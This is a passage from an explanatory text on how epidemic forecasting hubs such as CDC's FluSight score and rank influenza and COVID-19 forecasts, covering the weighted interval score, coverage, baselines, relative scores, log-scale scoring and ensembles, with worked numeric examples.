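
CDC's second change was to replace any score below −10 with −10. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so without this change, a single forecast that gave no probability to what happened would make a team's average for the whole season minus infinity. CDC also gave −10 to forecasts that a team failed to submit and to invalid ones, such as those whose probabilities added up to more than 1.1.

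A score of −10 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Reporting a smaller probability doesn't lower the score any further, so a team that thinks a bin has a 1 in 50,000 chance can report zero for it and move the probability to a bin where it might raise the score. Reporting zero improves the expected score for any bin that the team thinks has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance, which is a little above the cut-off. For example, if an outcome with a 1 in 10,000 chance occurs, an honest forecast scores −9.2 and a forecast of zero scores −10, but moving the probability to other bins raises the expected score by slightly more than this difference lowers it.

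Each such gain is tiny, so the cut-off probably distorted forecasts much less than the neighbouring bins did. Its effect on blunders was more visible. A team that ruled out what then happened lost 10 points, whether the cause was careless rounding or a badly wrong model. Some teams protected themselves against this. Delphi's system, described in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2018), mixed in a small share, at first 1%, of a forecast that treated all bins alike, which guaranteed a minimum score.

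CDC returned to counting a single bin in the 2019-20 season but kept the cut-off, according to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the return to Bracher's criticism and the organisers' published reply. Brooks and colleagues had already noted that when only one bin counts, a small correction to the height of the peak can lose a team many points.

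### Why quantiles needed another score

The COVID-19 hub collected quantiles from the start. Quantiles don't determine the probability of any exact number, which the log score needs. A team whose 50% quantile is 200 and whose 75% quantile is 240 has put 25% of its probability between these values, but its file doesn't show how much of that it gave to 215.

Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) set out the hubs' present score in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. They also considered filling the gaps in a quantile forecast by interpolation. They thought this could probably work between the quantiles but not outside the widest interval, where the result would depend almost entirely on the analyst's assumption about how fast the probability declines.

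Outcomes outside the widest interval are common in a hub. That interval should miss 2% of outcomes, so with 53 places even a perfectly calibrated model has about one miss a week at each horizon. Misses strongly affect an average log score, so the analyst's assumption would decide much of the ranking. If the hub asked for more extreme quantiles, the analyst would still need an assumption for outcomes beyond them, and teams may not be comfortable stating a 0.1% quantile for an epidemic they barely understand.

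### The interval score

The *interval score* needs only the two ends of a prediction interval. Let l be the lower end, u the upper end and y the outcome. The probability outside the interval is α (alpha), which is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% interval.

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

The interval score is the sum of two parts, and lower scores are better. The first part is the width of the interval. The second is a penalty that applies only if the outcome falls outside the interval. For each admission between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval, the penalty is 4 points for a 50% interval and 40 points for a 95% interval. The penalty is larger for the 95% interval because a miss is a more serious failure when the forecaster claimed to be nearly sure.

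The factor 2/α is what makes the score proper. Suppose a team considers raising the top of its 95% interval by one admission. This adds 1 to the width, but reduces the penalty by 40 if the outcome is above the interval. The change improves the team's expected score if the team thinks the chance of such an outcome is greater than 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The team therefore does best by putting the top where it sees a 2.5% chance of a higher outcome, which is the 97.5% quantile that the hub asked for. The same reasoning applies to the bottom.

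This argument assumes that everyone reports the same level. Cooke (2022), in *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, shows what happens if they don't. For a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an honest 90% interval has an expected score of 0.95, an honest 80% interval 0.90, and an honest 2% interval around the middle only 0.51. An expert who could choose the level would pick the narrowest interval, which conveys almost nothing. Cooke finds the score's trade-off between overconfidence and width counter-intuitive. The objection has less force for hubs, because every team submits the same fixed levels, but it does mean that interval scores from different levels are not comparable.

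### The weighted interval score

The *weighted interval score* (WIS) combines the interval scores at all the levels that a hub collects, together with the error of the median. For K intervals with outside probabilities α₁ to α_K and a median m, the formula is

WIS = [ ½ × |y − m| + (α₁/2) × IS₁ + … + (α_K/2) × IS_K ] ÷ (K + ½)

where |y − m| is the distance between the outcome and the median, and IS₁ to IS_K are the interval scores. FluSight and the COVID-19 hub have 11 intervals, so they divide by 11.5. The weight α/2 is small for wide intervals, at 0.01 for the 98% interval, and large for narrow ones, at 0.45 for the 10% interval. This offsets the large penalties in the wide intervals.

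For example, a forecast with only two intervals might have a median of 100 admissions, a 50% interval of 80 to 125 and a 95% interval of 50 to 190. The hospitals then report 150 admissions.

| Part of the forecast | Weight | Width | Distance outside × penalty | Weighted width | Weighted miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median 100 | 0.5 | – | 50 | – | 25 |
| 50% interval, 80 to 125 | 0.25 | 45 | 25 × 4 = 100 | 11.25 | 25 |
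| 95% interval, 50 to 190 | 0.025 | 140 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 14.75 | 50 |
| Divided by 2.5 | | | | 5.9 | 20 |

The WIS is 5.9 + 20 = 25.9. It is measured in admissions, like the error of a point forecast. A point forecast of 100 would have been off by 50. The full forecast scores better because its intervals allowed for higher numbers. If the hospitals had reported exactly 100, the point forecast would have had no error, but the full forecast would still have scored 5.9 because of its uncertainty.

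The organisers' software reports the two parts separately, so a team can see whether it lost points by being vague or by missing the outcome. The 5.9 is the width, also called dispersion, and the 20 is underprediction, because the outcome was above the forecast. If it had been below the forecast, the second part would have been overprediction. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) warn in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* that a large underprediction figure does not prove that a model is biased. Even a well-calibrated forecast can have unequal amounts of overprediction and underprediction, for instance if its few large errors all came during one sudden surge.

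Suppose another team forecasts the same median of 100 but with about half the spread, giving a 50% interval of 90 to 112 and a 95% interval of 75 to 145. At 150 admissions, its WIS is 30.1, worse than the first team's 25.9. If the hospitals had reported 105, it would have scored 3.9 and the first team 6.9. Narrower intervals improve a team's average score only if its forecasts are close often enough to make up for the larger penalties when they miss.

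### The same score from quantiles

The WIS can also be computed one quantile at a time, without any intervals. The score for a single quantile is its distance from the outcome multiplied by a factor. If the outcome is above the quantile, the factor is twice the quantile's probability level. If the outcome is below, it is twice the remaining probability. The WIS is the plain average over all the quantiles. For the forecast above, with an outcome of 150:

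| Level | Quantile | Distance from 150 | Factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 50 | 100 | 2 × 0.025 | 5 |
| 25% | 80 | 70 | 2 × 0.25 | 35 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 2 × 0.5 | 50 |
| 75% | 125 | 25 | 2 × 0.75 | 37.5 |
| 97.5% | 190 | 40 | 2 × 0.025 | 2 |

The scores add up to 129.5, and 129.5 ÷ 5 = 25.9, as before.

The factors are unequal so that the expected penalty is lowest when the quantile is in the right place. Outcomes should fall below a 75% quantile three times out of four, so an outcome above it is penalised three times as much for each admission of error as one below it. This score is also called the pinball loss, and modellers can train a model by minimising it directly.

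The two forms agree because an interval score is the sum of the scores of its two ends, divided by α. For the 50% interval, (35 + 37.5) ÷ 0.5 = 145, which is the width of 45 plus the penalty of 100. The WIS weights each interval score by α/2, which cancels the division by α, so every quantile counts equally.

### The link to the continuous ranked probability score

With more and more evenly spaced quantiles, this average approaches a standard score for complete forecasts, the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). To calculate it, take every possible number x and find the forecast's probability that the outcome is at or below x. Compare this with what turned out to be true, which is 0 for every x below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. Square the difference, and add up the squares over all x:

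CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast's probability of an outcome up to x, and the bracket equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecast gives 100 and 200 admissions a 50% chance each, and the outcome is 150. F(x) and the bracket differ by 0.5 between 100 and 200 and are equal elsewhere, so the CRPS is 100 × 0.5² = 25.

The WIS gives slightly more weight to the extremes than the CRPS does, because the hubs' quantile levels are closer together near the ends (1%, 2.5%, 97.5% and 99%). The difference hardly matters in practice. Bracher and colleagues computed both scores for 26 models from FluSight's 2016-17 season and found almost perfect agreement.

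The CRPS itself is useful for the sampled trajectories that FluSight now accepts. *Tools for Scoring and Evaluating Hubverse Model Outputs*, by Krystalli, Reich and colleagues, offers it for scoring samples one week at a time, but the links between weeks then have no effect on the score. To score linked weeks together, the software offers the *energy score*, which extends the CRPS to several quantities at once. It measures how far the sampled paths lie from the path the epidemic took, with a reduction for the spread among the samples.

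### When the log score and the WIS disagree

The log score depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome, whereas the WIS also depends on how far the rest of the forecast was from the outcome. The two scores usually lead to similar conclusions, but they can disagree when all the forecasts gave the outcome a low probability. Bracher and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome of 190 and two invented forecasts, F and G. Both forecasts are negative binomial distributions, a standard choice for counts that vary more than pure chance would produce.

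| | Forecast F | Forecast G |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 80 |
| Standard deviation | 31 | 26.8 |
| 95% quantile | 118 | 128 |
| Log score at 190 (higher is better) | −9.37 | −9.69 |
| WIS at 190 (lower is better) | 105.3 | 88.9 |

The WIS values come from the *Correction* by Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022), which replaced the original paper's values of 103.9 and 87.8. The conclusion is the same with either pair.

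F has the better log score because its distribution is wider and puts slightly more probability on 190, roughly 1 in 12,000 against 1 in 16,000 for G. G has the better WIS because nearly all its quantiles are closer to 190.

The better score depends on what the forecast is for. For planning capacity, the WIS gives the more sensible ranking. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds with G and 118 with F, both far too few, but with G ten more patients would have had a bed. The log score is better suited to judging which model describes the epidemic correctly, because what matters then is how much probability each model gave to what happened, not how close its forecast came. Bracher and colleagues also suggest the log score where a single misguided forecast would do great harm. A model that all but rules out a catastrophe should then be penalized heavily, and the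 WIS may be too lenient.

They preferred the WIS for COVID-19 deaths because forecasters had little history to learn from and would often be badly wrong. Under the log score, a few weeks of very bad forecasts would dominate the average or require another arbitrary cut-off. The log score was also not available for quantiles, which were what the hubs could collect.

The WIS and the log score disagreed about two related models, FluOutlook_Mech and FluOutlook_MechAug, in the 2016-17 influenza forecasts. Both models had reasonably accurate medians but left too little probability for surprises, so their WIS was comparatively good and their log score exceptionally poor. In the same comparison, the WIS agreed remarkably well with the multibin log score. The WIS, a proper score that takes distance into account, thus gave much the same tolerance for near misses that CDC had wanted from counting neighbouring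 bins. All the scores agreed on the three best models, so the choice of score mattered more for some of the weaker ones.

Neither score includes the actual losses from unused beds and bed shortages, which differ between hospitals. Some researchers have proposed scores that do (see the section on decisions).

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside a model's prediction intervals of a given level. If 40 of 50 outcomes were inside the 95% intervals, coverage at that level is 80%. Coverage should ideally match the stated level, so 80% is too low for 95% intervals and would be too high for 50% intervals. A model is overconfident if its coverage is too low and underconfident if its coverage is too high.

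Coverage is easy to explain and directly tests whether 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time. It isn't enough on its own because it doesn't account for width. An interval from zero to the state's whole population always contains the outcome. Requiring exactly 95% coverage doesn't help, since a team could submit that interval 19 times out of 20 and one that can't contain the outcome the other time. Its forecasts would be useless despite having exactly 95% coverage. The WIS would penalize the 19 intervals for their width and the last one for missing the outcome.

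Honest forecasts can also rank differently on coverage and WIS. Bracher and colleagues compared two statistical models, KCDE and SARIMA, on one-week-ahead forecasts of influenza-like illness in 2016-17. SARIMA's 80% intervals were closer to their stated level, covering 88% of the outcomes, while KCDE's covered all of them. The two models' intervals had similar widths, but KCDE had the better average WIS, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35, because its misses at the narrower intervals were smaller.

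*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that a mechanistic model, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, had the lowest (best) average WIS in 2022–23, 42.2, but its 95% intervals covered only 78% of outcomes. Another entry, UMass-trends_ensemble, covered 89% and had an average WIS of 53.9. The two averages are not exactly comparable because MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH skipped 6% of the forecasts. A hospital could reasonably choose MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH for its central estimate and still treat its 95% range as too narrow.

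Conversely, a good score can hide poor calibration. Cooke gives the example of an expert who assigns a probability of one half to heads on each of 100 coin tosses. Each toss scores the same whether it lands heads or tails, so the total score is the same for 50 heads as for 100, but counting the heads would reveal the poor calibration in the second case. Coverage is a count of this kind, so evaluators report it alongside the WIS. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, which covers influenza forecasts up to 2025, still uses both, with coverage at the 50% and 95% levels.

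Estimating coverage takes many outcomes, and outcomes from the same week are not independent. When influenza rises early, it rises in many states at once, and a model that misses the rise in one state tends to miss it in the others. In one week of November 2022, the FluSight ensemble's 95% intervals for the following week covered 29% of outcomes, compared with 81% over the whole season and all horizons. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal statistical tests of calibration in most applied work because the tests assume more independent evidence than a season provides.

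### Scoring the trend categories

FluSight's direction-of-change forecasts assign probabilities to five categories, so the log score works for them without any change. The categories also have an order, which the log score does not use. Suppose admissions show a large increase, and two teams had submitted these forecasts:

| Category | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Large decrease | 5% | 40% |
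| Decrease | 10% | 25% |
| Stable | 25% | 10% |
| Increase | 40% | 5% |
| Large increase | 20% | 20% |

Both teams gave the outcome a probability of 20%, so they have the same log score, ln(0.2) = −1.61. But Team A expected a rise and Team B expected a fall, and Team A's forecast would have been much more useful to an official.

The *ranked probability score* distinguishes between the two forecasts. It is the CRPS for ordered categories, calculated by summing the squared differences between the running totals of a team's probabilities, from the lowest category upwards, and those of the outcome. Team A's running totals are 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.80 and 1. For a large increase, the outcome's totals are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Team A's score is 0.05² + 0.15² + 0.40² + 0.80² = 0.83. Team B's is 1.79, and lower scores are better.

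Krystalli and colleagues' software calculates both the ranked probability score and the log score if the organisers supply the order of the categories, and only the log score if they don't. The ranked probability score seems the better match for FluSight's categories. Late hospital reports can move a state from "stable" to "increase" after the forecast, and a team that put most of its probability on "stable" should lose little. The score is also proper, so it allows for near misses without the faults of the multibin score. CDC's evaluation of the 2023-24 season gives scores for the admissions forecasts but not for the trend categories.

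Forecasts of the peak week are harder to score when two weeks tie for the highest count. Under FluSight's early rules, CDC added together the probabilities of all the tied weeks and their neighbours. Under last season's rules, CDC did not score any place with a tie, and expected ties to be rare if they happened at all.

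## Comparing models over a season

A model that forecast every target in FluSight's 2022-23 season has 6,240 scores, one for each combination of 30 weeks, 52 places and four horizons. To rank the models, evaluators have to reduce each model's scores to one number. They choose a simple forecast to compare the models with, decide how to treat forecasts that a team never submitted, and decide how much weight to give California relative to Wyoming. Each choice has more than one defensible option, and the ranking can depend on which one they pick.

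### The baseline

A WIS of 25.9 would be excellent for California at the peak of a bad winter and poor for Wyoming in May. Evaluators therefore divide a model's score by the score of a baseline, a simple forecast that doesn't require modelling the epidemic.

The American hubs build each place's baseline from its own past figures. Suppose a state reported 60, 65, 55, 70, 45 and 90 admissions in six consecutive weeks.

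- The median is the last observed value, 90, at every horizon.
- The weekly changes were +5, −10, +15, −25 and +45. The organisers add the mirror image of each, which makes ten changes: 5, 10, 15, 25 and 45 in both directions.
- Adding the ten changes to 90 gives ten possible values for next week. The 50% interval runs from 75 to 105 and the 95% interval from 45 to 135.

The real baseline uses all earlier weeks, smooths the result and cuts it off at zero, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus that borrows the hubs' baseline, calls it a "symmetrized random-walk". The mirror images keep the baseline neutral, because without them it would predict a further rise in a state where admissions had mostly risen.

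Suppose the state then reports 150 admissions. This is outside both intervals, and the baseline's WIS is

[ ½ × 60 + 0.25 × (30 + 45 × 4) + 0.025 × (90 + 15 × 40) ] ÷ 2.5 = 39.9

In the previous section, the forecast with a median of 100 had a WIS of 25.9 for the same outcome. Its relative WIS is 25.9 ÷ 39.9 = 0.65, so its score was 35% lower than the baseline's.

The baseline is much harder to beat when the reported number changes little from week to week. If the state had reported 90 again, the baseline would have scored 3.9 and the other forecast 7.9, giving the other forecast a relative WIS of about 2. A model's average therefore depends partly on how many flat weeks the season had.

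The baseline's intervals draw on quiet and busy weeks alike, so they don't widen when an epidemic speeds up. In 2022-23, the FluSight baseline's 95% intervals covered only 74% of outcomes.

### When a team skips some forecasts

Teams join late, miss deadlines or leave out places, so a plain average of their scores can be badly misleading. For example, if a hub has one easy target and one hard one, a model that forecasts only the easy one can get a better average score than a more accurate model that forecasts both.

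| | Easy target | Hard target | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Model A | 8 | 90 | 49 |
| Model B | 9 | none | 9 |

B has by far the best mean, although A beat it on the only target that both forecast. The pairwise method, which Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, used for the original US COVID-19 hub, removes this advantage by comparing each pair of models only on the forecasts that both submitted:

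- A against the baseline: (8 + 90) ÷ (10 + 100) = 0.891
- B against the baseline: 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9
- A against B: 8 ÷ 9 = 0.889, and B against A: 9 ÷ 8 = 1.125

Each model's result is the geometric mean of its ratios, including a ratio of 1 with itself. The geometric mean of three numbers, for example, is the cube root of their product. It suits ratios because being twice as good as one model and half as good as another cancel out. The geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, whereas their ordinary average is 1.25.

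| | Ratios | Geometric mean | Divided by the baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 0.889, 0.891 | 0.925 | 0.86 |
| Model B | 1, 1.125, 0.9 | 1.004 | 0.93 |
| Baseline | 1, 1.122, 1.111 | 1.076 | 1 |

Relative WIS adjusts for which forecasts each model submitted, which can change whether a model beats the baseline. In FluSight's 2022-23 season, the baseline had an average WIS of 67.69. UNC_IDD-InfluPaint had a better average, 61.14, but its relative WIS was 1.05, slightly worse than the baseline. It had submitted 76% of the forecasts, and the missing ones were evidently harder than average. VTSanghani-ExogModel, which submitted 80% of the forecasts, had a worse average than the baseline, 72.30, but a slightly better relative WIS, 0.98.

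The method has two weaknesses. It assumes that B would have done about as well on the hard target, relative to the other models, as it did on the easy one. This is too generous if B's team withheld the forecast because it looked bad. A's relative WIS also depends on which other models entered. With only A and the baseline, it would be 0.89 instead of 0.86.

Another solution is to fill the gaps with the baseline's score. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for general forecasting models, does this for any task where a model fails to produce a forecast. In the example, B would have an average of 54.5 and a relative score of 0.99. This removes any gain from skipping hard weeks, but it also penalizes a good team that joined in January.

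### Relative WIS means different things in different reports

CDC used a simpler calculation for FluSight's 2023-24 season, comparing each model only with the baseline. It divided the geometric mean of a model's WIS values by the geometric mean of the baseline's values for the same forecasts. In the example, A's geometric mean is √(8 × 90) = 26.8 and the baseline's is √(10 × 100) = 31.6, so A's relative WIS is 0.85.

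In England, *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections* (Manley, Bayley and colleagues, 2024) used the pairwise method without dividing by the baseline, and calculated the result separately for each weekly round. A value of 1 is therefore the average of the models compared, so adding one very bad model would make all the others look better.

| Method | Model A | Model B | Baseline |
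|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, divided by the baseline's result (FluSight, 2021-22 and 2022-23) | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Ratio of geometric means (FluSight, 2023-24) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Pairwise, without the division (England, 2021-22) | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

All three methods rank A first here, but B beats the baseline by 7%, 10% or 7%, depending on the method. A reader who took the last row to be relative to a baseline would think B had only matched it. CDC's figure of 0.85 differs slightly from what the agency would have published, because in 2023-24 it first converted the admissions to logarithms.

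Evaluators also have to decide whether to average scores before or after dividing a model's score by the baseline's. Averaging the scores first lets the targets with the largest scores dominate. Calculating a ratio for every date and place and then averaging the ratios gives each equal weight. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026), which evaluates a hub for estimating the shares of coronavirus variants, tried both methods. The results were similar, though individual models scored slightly better relative to the baseline when every combination of horizon, date and place counted equally.

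### A different baseline can change the conclusion

Beating a baseline means little if the baseline is poor. *Mind the Baseline*, a preprint whose code Stapper (2025) published, tested ten kinds of baseline on data from COVID-19 and influenza hubs. Between 10% and 93% of the influenza models beat the baseline, depending on which baseline was used. No baseline met all the preprint's criteria for a good one, and the best-calibrated baselines were not necessarily the most accurate.

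The preprint also found that some baselines put the models in a substantially different order. This can happen when forecasts are missing, because the models' scores are then divided by different numbers. If all the scores were divided by the same number, the order couldn't change. Suppose the baseline in the earlier example had scored 12 instead of 10 on the easy target. With CDC's geometric means, A's relative WIS would be √(720 ÷ 1,200) = 0.77 and B's would be 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. B would now be ahead, although neither model's forecasts had changed. The baseline's worse score helps B more because the easy target is the only one B forecast, but one of two for A. The pairwise method would still put A first, by 0.80 to 0.82, because it includes the direct comparison between them.

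*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* notes that its results depend on the choice of baseline, and that the right choice for epidemics isn't obvious. Evaluators can keep the same baseline from year to year and also publish scores against a second one. If a model beats only one of the two, the evidence that it is useful is weaker.

### Scoring on the log scale

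WIS is measured in admissions, so places with many admissions have larger scores. Suppose a large state reports 2,000 admissions and a small one reports 100, and, for simplicity, each model forecasts only one number per state.

| | Large state (2,000) | Small state (100) | Mean error | Mean error on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1,900 | 50 | 75 | 0.37 |
| Model Y | 1,800 | 95 | 102.5 | 0.08 |

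X has the better average error, although it forecast half the true number in the small state and Y was within 10% in both.

The log scale replaces every forecast and outcome with its natural logarithm before scoring. The error is then ln(outcome) − ln(forecast), which depends only on the ratio between them. For the forecast with a WIS of 25.9, the calculation uses the same factors as before:

| Level | Quantile | ln(150) − ln(quantile) | Factor | Score |
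|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 50 | 1.099 | 0.05 | 0.055 |
| 25% | 80 | 0.629 | 0.5 | 0.314 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.405 | 1 | 0.405 |
| 75% | 125 | 0.182 | 1.5 | 0.273 |
| 97.5% | 190 | −0.236 (distance 0.236) | 0.05 | 0.012 |

The scores add up to 1.06, and dividing by 5 gives 0.212. A single-number forecast that was too low by a factor of about 1.24 would have scored the same. If every number in the example were ten times larger, the ordinary WIS would be 259, but the log-scale score would still be 0.212.

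Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, give two further reasons for using the log scale. The first is that epidemics grow multiplicatively. Suppose admissions double from 100 to 200. A forecaster who predicted 100 is off by 100 admissions, and one who predicted 400 is off by 200. On the log scale both errors are ln(2) = 0.69, because each forecaster misjudged growth by a factor of two. Scoring the original counts therefore penalises missing a rise less than exaggerating it by the same factor.

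The second reason for using the log scale is statistical. If the uncertainty of a good forecast grows in proportion to the number it predicts, even a perfect forecaster has a higher average WIS in a large country, and the log scale removes this effect. Bosse's team checked the assumption on the European COVID-19 hub's ensemble. Among case forecasts two weeks ahead, those with a median ten times as high had a WIS about 7.5 times as high, which is close to proportional. On the log scale, scores were slightly higher for smaller numbers.

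The team then compared seven models on both scales, using forecasts of cases and deaths in 32 countries from March 2021 to December 2022. The models' ranking on any single forecast mostly stayed the same, but their ranking by average score changed considerably because the log scale gave weight to different weeks and countries. The log scale penalized forecasts more for missing the start of a rise and less for continuing to rise past a peak, so one model that often overshot moved up the ranking. The hub's ensemble ranked first on both scales. The baseline did worse on the log scale because its intervals often reached down to zero, which is extremely far from any positive count in relative terms. The researchers removed a few wildly wrong forecasts that would otherwise have dominated the averages, so the comparison is tidier than a real evaluation would be.

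FluSight's 2022-23 results show the same pattern. The same five models led on both the ordinary and log scales, though some of them changed places. At least five lower-ranked models beat the baseline on one scale but not the other. JHU_IDD-CovidSP, a mechanistic model from Johns Hopkins, changed the most, with a relative WIS of 1.88 on ordinary counts and 0.82 on the log scale. The most likely reason is that a few of its admissions forecasts missed by very large amounts, which the log scale shrinks.

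Evaluators who score forecasts on the log scale usually add 1 to every forecast and outcome, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A forecast of 0 admissions when 1 arrives then has an error of ln(2) − ln(1) = 0.69, about the same as a forecast of 1,000 when 2,000 arrive, though the second error is far more serious for hospitals. Adding 10 instead of 1 reduces the first error to 0.10 and hardly changes the second. Bosse's team suggests choosing the added number by checking how much weight each place receives as a result.

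The choice of scale depends on what the evaluators want to reward. Bracher and colleagues, who proposed the WIS for the hubs, think it is right for places with more patients to count for more. A health department in a smaller state, or an official who wants early warning while numbers are low, has more reason to look at the log scale. Bosse's team recommends publishing scores on both scales.

### Who is in the ranking

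CDC applied these rules to the 2023-24 season:

- A model needed at least 75% of all possible forecasts, counted over weeks and places, to enter the ranking.
- National forecasts did not count, because national admissions are so much larger than any state's.
- CDC converted forecasts and outcomes to natural logarithms before calculating the WIS.
- It calculated relative WIS from geometric means, so that it could compare models that had covered different places.

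In the two seasons before that, the main ranking used ordinary counts and the pairwise method, with the log scale as a check. Leaving out the national forecasts makes a large difference on ordinary counts, because their errors can be as large as those of all the states combined. On the log scale, the country would count as only one of 53 locations. In those seasons CDC also rounded the teams' quantiles outwards to whole admissions, so that no model was penalized for missing an interval by less than one admission.

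With a 75% threshold, any two models in the ranking share at least half of all possible forecasts, which makes the pairwise comparisons reasonably reliable. Others have used or recommended lower thresholds. The Cramer study required forecasts in at least 47 of 79 weeks, and Bosse and colleagues advise a minimum of 50% in their guide to the scoring software.

A strict threshold for the number of forecasts submitted can exclude a model that people would want to know about. While influenza rose steeply and peaked between October 2022 and January 2023, only one model, LUCompUncertLab-humanjudgment, had 95% intervals that covered more than 80% of outcomes. Its name suggests that it collected people's own predictions, and it had too few forecasts over the whole season to enter the main ranking. In the latest season, CDC ranked 39 of 53 models and named ten that had fallen below the 75% threshold,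 including one from its own Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics. The FluSight ensemble had used forecasts from all ten in the weeks when they submitted, so the ranking omits some models that contributed to the published forecast.

Ranking models by the geometric mean of their scores can favour slightly overconfident models, because it amounts to averaging logged scores. Logging the finished scores makes the WIS improper, although logging the forecasts does not. Bosse and colleagues simulated outcomes with a true spread of 1 and found that a forecaster who reported a spread of 0.9 had the best expected logged score. A single perfect score of 0 would also make a model's geometric mean 0. It is unclear how much these problems affected FluSight, and they matter less if the evaluators average scores in groups first. Dividing by a baseline is also strictly improper, but forecasters widely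 regard it as harmless.

### How certain a ranking is

A model's errors in the same week tend to be similar across states, so, as with coverage, its thousands of scores are not independent. Treating them as if they were makes even a small difference in relative WIS look more reliable than it is.

By a standard formula, if the errors in n places all have a correlation of ρ (rho) with each other, their average is as uncertain as the average error of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent places. With 52 places and a correlation of 0.5, an invented but not extreme value, that is 52 ÷ 26.5, or about two independent places.

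Statistical tests that treat correlated forecasts as independent give false confidence. Suppose model A scores better than model B on 4,160 of the 6,240 forecasts in a season. If the models were equally good and the forecasts independent, a split this uneven would be practically impossible. Now suppose an evaluator first averages the scores for each week and finds A ahead in 20 of the 30 weeks, which is also two thirds. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time. Bosse and colleagues recommend this kind of averaging before using the Wilcoxon rank-sum test or similar tests. Even 30 overstates the number of independent comparisons, because teams forecast the same week in up to four successive rounds.

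The number of models also makes comparison harder. The 39 models in CDC's latest ranking form 741 pairs. If all the models were equally good and an evaluator tested every pair at the usual 5% level, about 37 pairs would appear to differ. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* reports differences in scores for the European COVID-19 hub without a formal test, because it was unclear how best to compare so many models. This is more cautious than reporting many small p-values, but readers have to guess which differences would persist in another season.

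Models can also make the same mistakes, since many teams use the same data and similar methods. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) suggests that hubs publish how strongly the errors of different models correlate, so that readers can see clusters of similar models. Five models ranked next to each other may use much the same approach, and the gaps between them are then of little help in choosing a method.

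States go through similar epidemics, so collecting forecasts for more of them still tests models under a narrow range of conditions. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee, 2025) tested 14 models on 324 simulated epidemics that varied in the severity of the disease and how people's mobility changed. The ranking depended strongly on the phase of the epidemic. A statistical model that used past hospitalisations, infections and mobility had an average rank of 2.6 when each infected person was infecting between 1.2 and 3 others. When each was infecting between 0.5 and 0.8, its average rank was 6.3 and six models did better. A mechanistic model that used mobility data was the best when transmission was lowest, but seven models beat it when transmission was high. The simulated data lacked the late reports and gaps found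 in real hospital data, so the exact ranks may not carry over to a hub. But the order of these two models in a season's ranking would depend on how many of the scored weeks fell into each phase.

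## Combining the forecasts into an ensemble

A health official needs a forecast for January in December, but evaluators can rank the models only after the season. Last season's best model isn't a safe choice. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) compared 21 influenza models over seven past seasons and found that ten did better, in at least one season, than the model with the best overall average. Hubs therefore publish an ensemble. Organisers decide how to combine the forecasts, which ones to include, and whether to give some models more weight.

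### Why combining helps

Suppose two models forecast 130 and 180 admissions and hospitals report 150. The models are off by 20 and 30, but their average, 155, is off by 5, because one forecast was too low and the other too high. If the models had forecast 180 and 190, their average would have been off by 35, the average of the two errors. The averaged forecast's error is never larger than the models' average error, and it is smaller whenever the forecasts fall on both sides of the outcome. The same holds for the WIS if organisers average the forecasts quantile by quantile. The best single model may still beat the average, but nobody knows beforehand which model that will be.

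The size of the gain depends on how similar the models' errors are. Suppose N models are equally accurate, none of them tends to be too high or too low, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average, as a share of a single model's error, is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

| Number of models | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Similar errors (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 86% |
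| 10 | 32% | 80% |
| 28 | 19% | 78% |

*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* reports an average correlation of 0.6 between models' errors in case forecasts at the original COVID-19 hub from July 2020 to December 2022. The figure is rough, because different pairs of models overlapped in different periods. The researchers sorted the models into four groups and found an average correlation of 0.91 within groups, so the hub had a few families of similar models rather than dozens of independent ones. With errors this similar, expanding an ensemble from 10 models to 28 hardly improves it. Adding a mediocre model that makes different mistakes can help more than adding another model like the best one.

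The formula also assumes that the models have no bias in common. If nearly all of them forecast a continued rise just before admissions peak, the ensemble will too.

### Mean, median and linear pool

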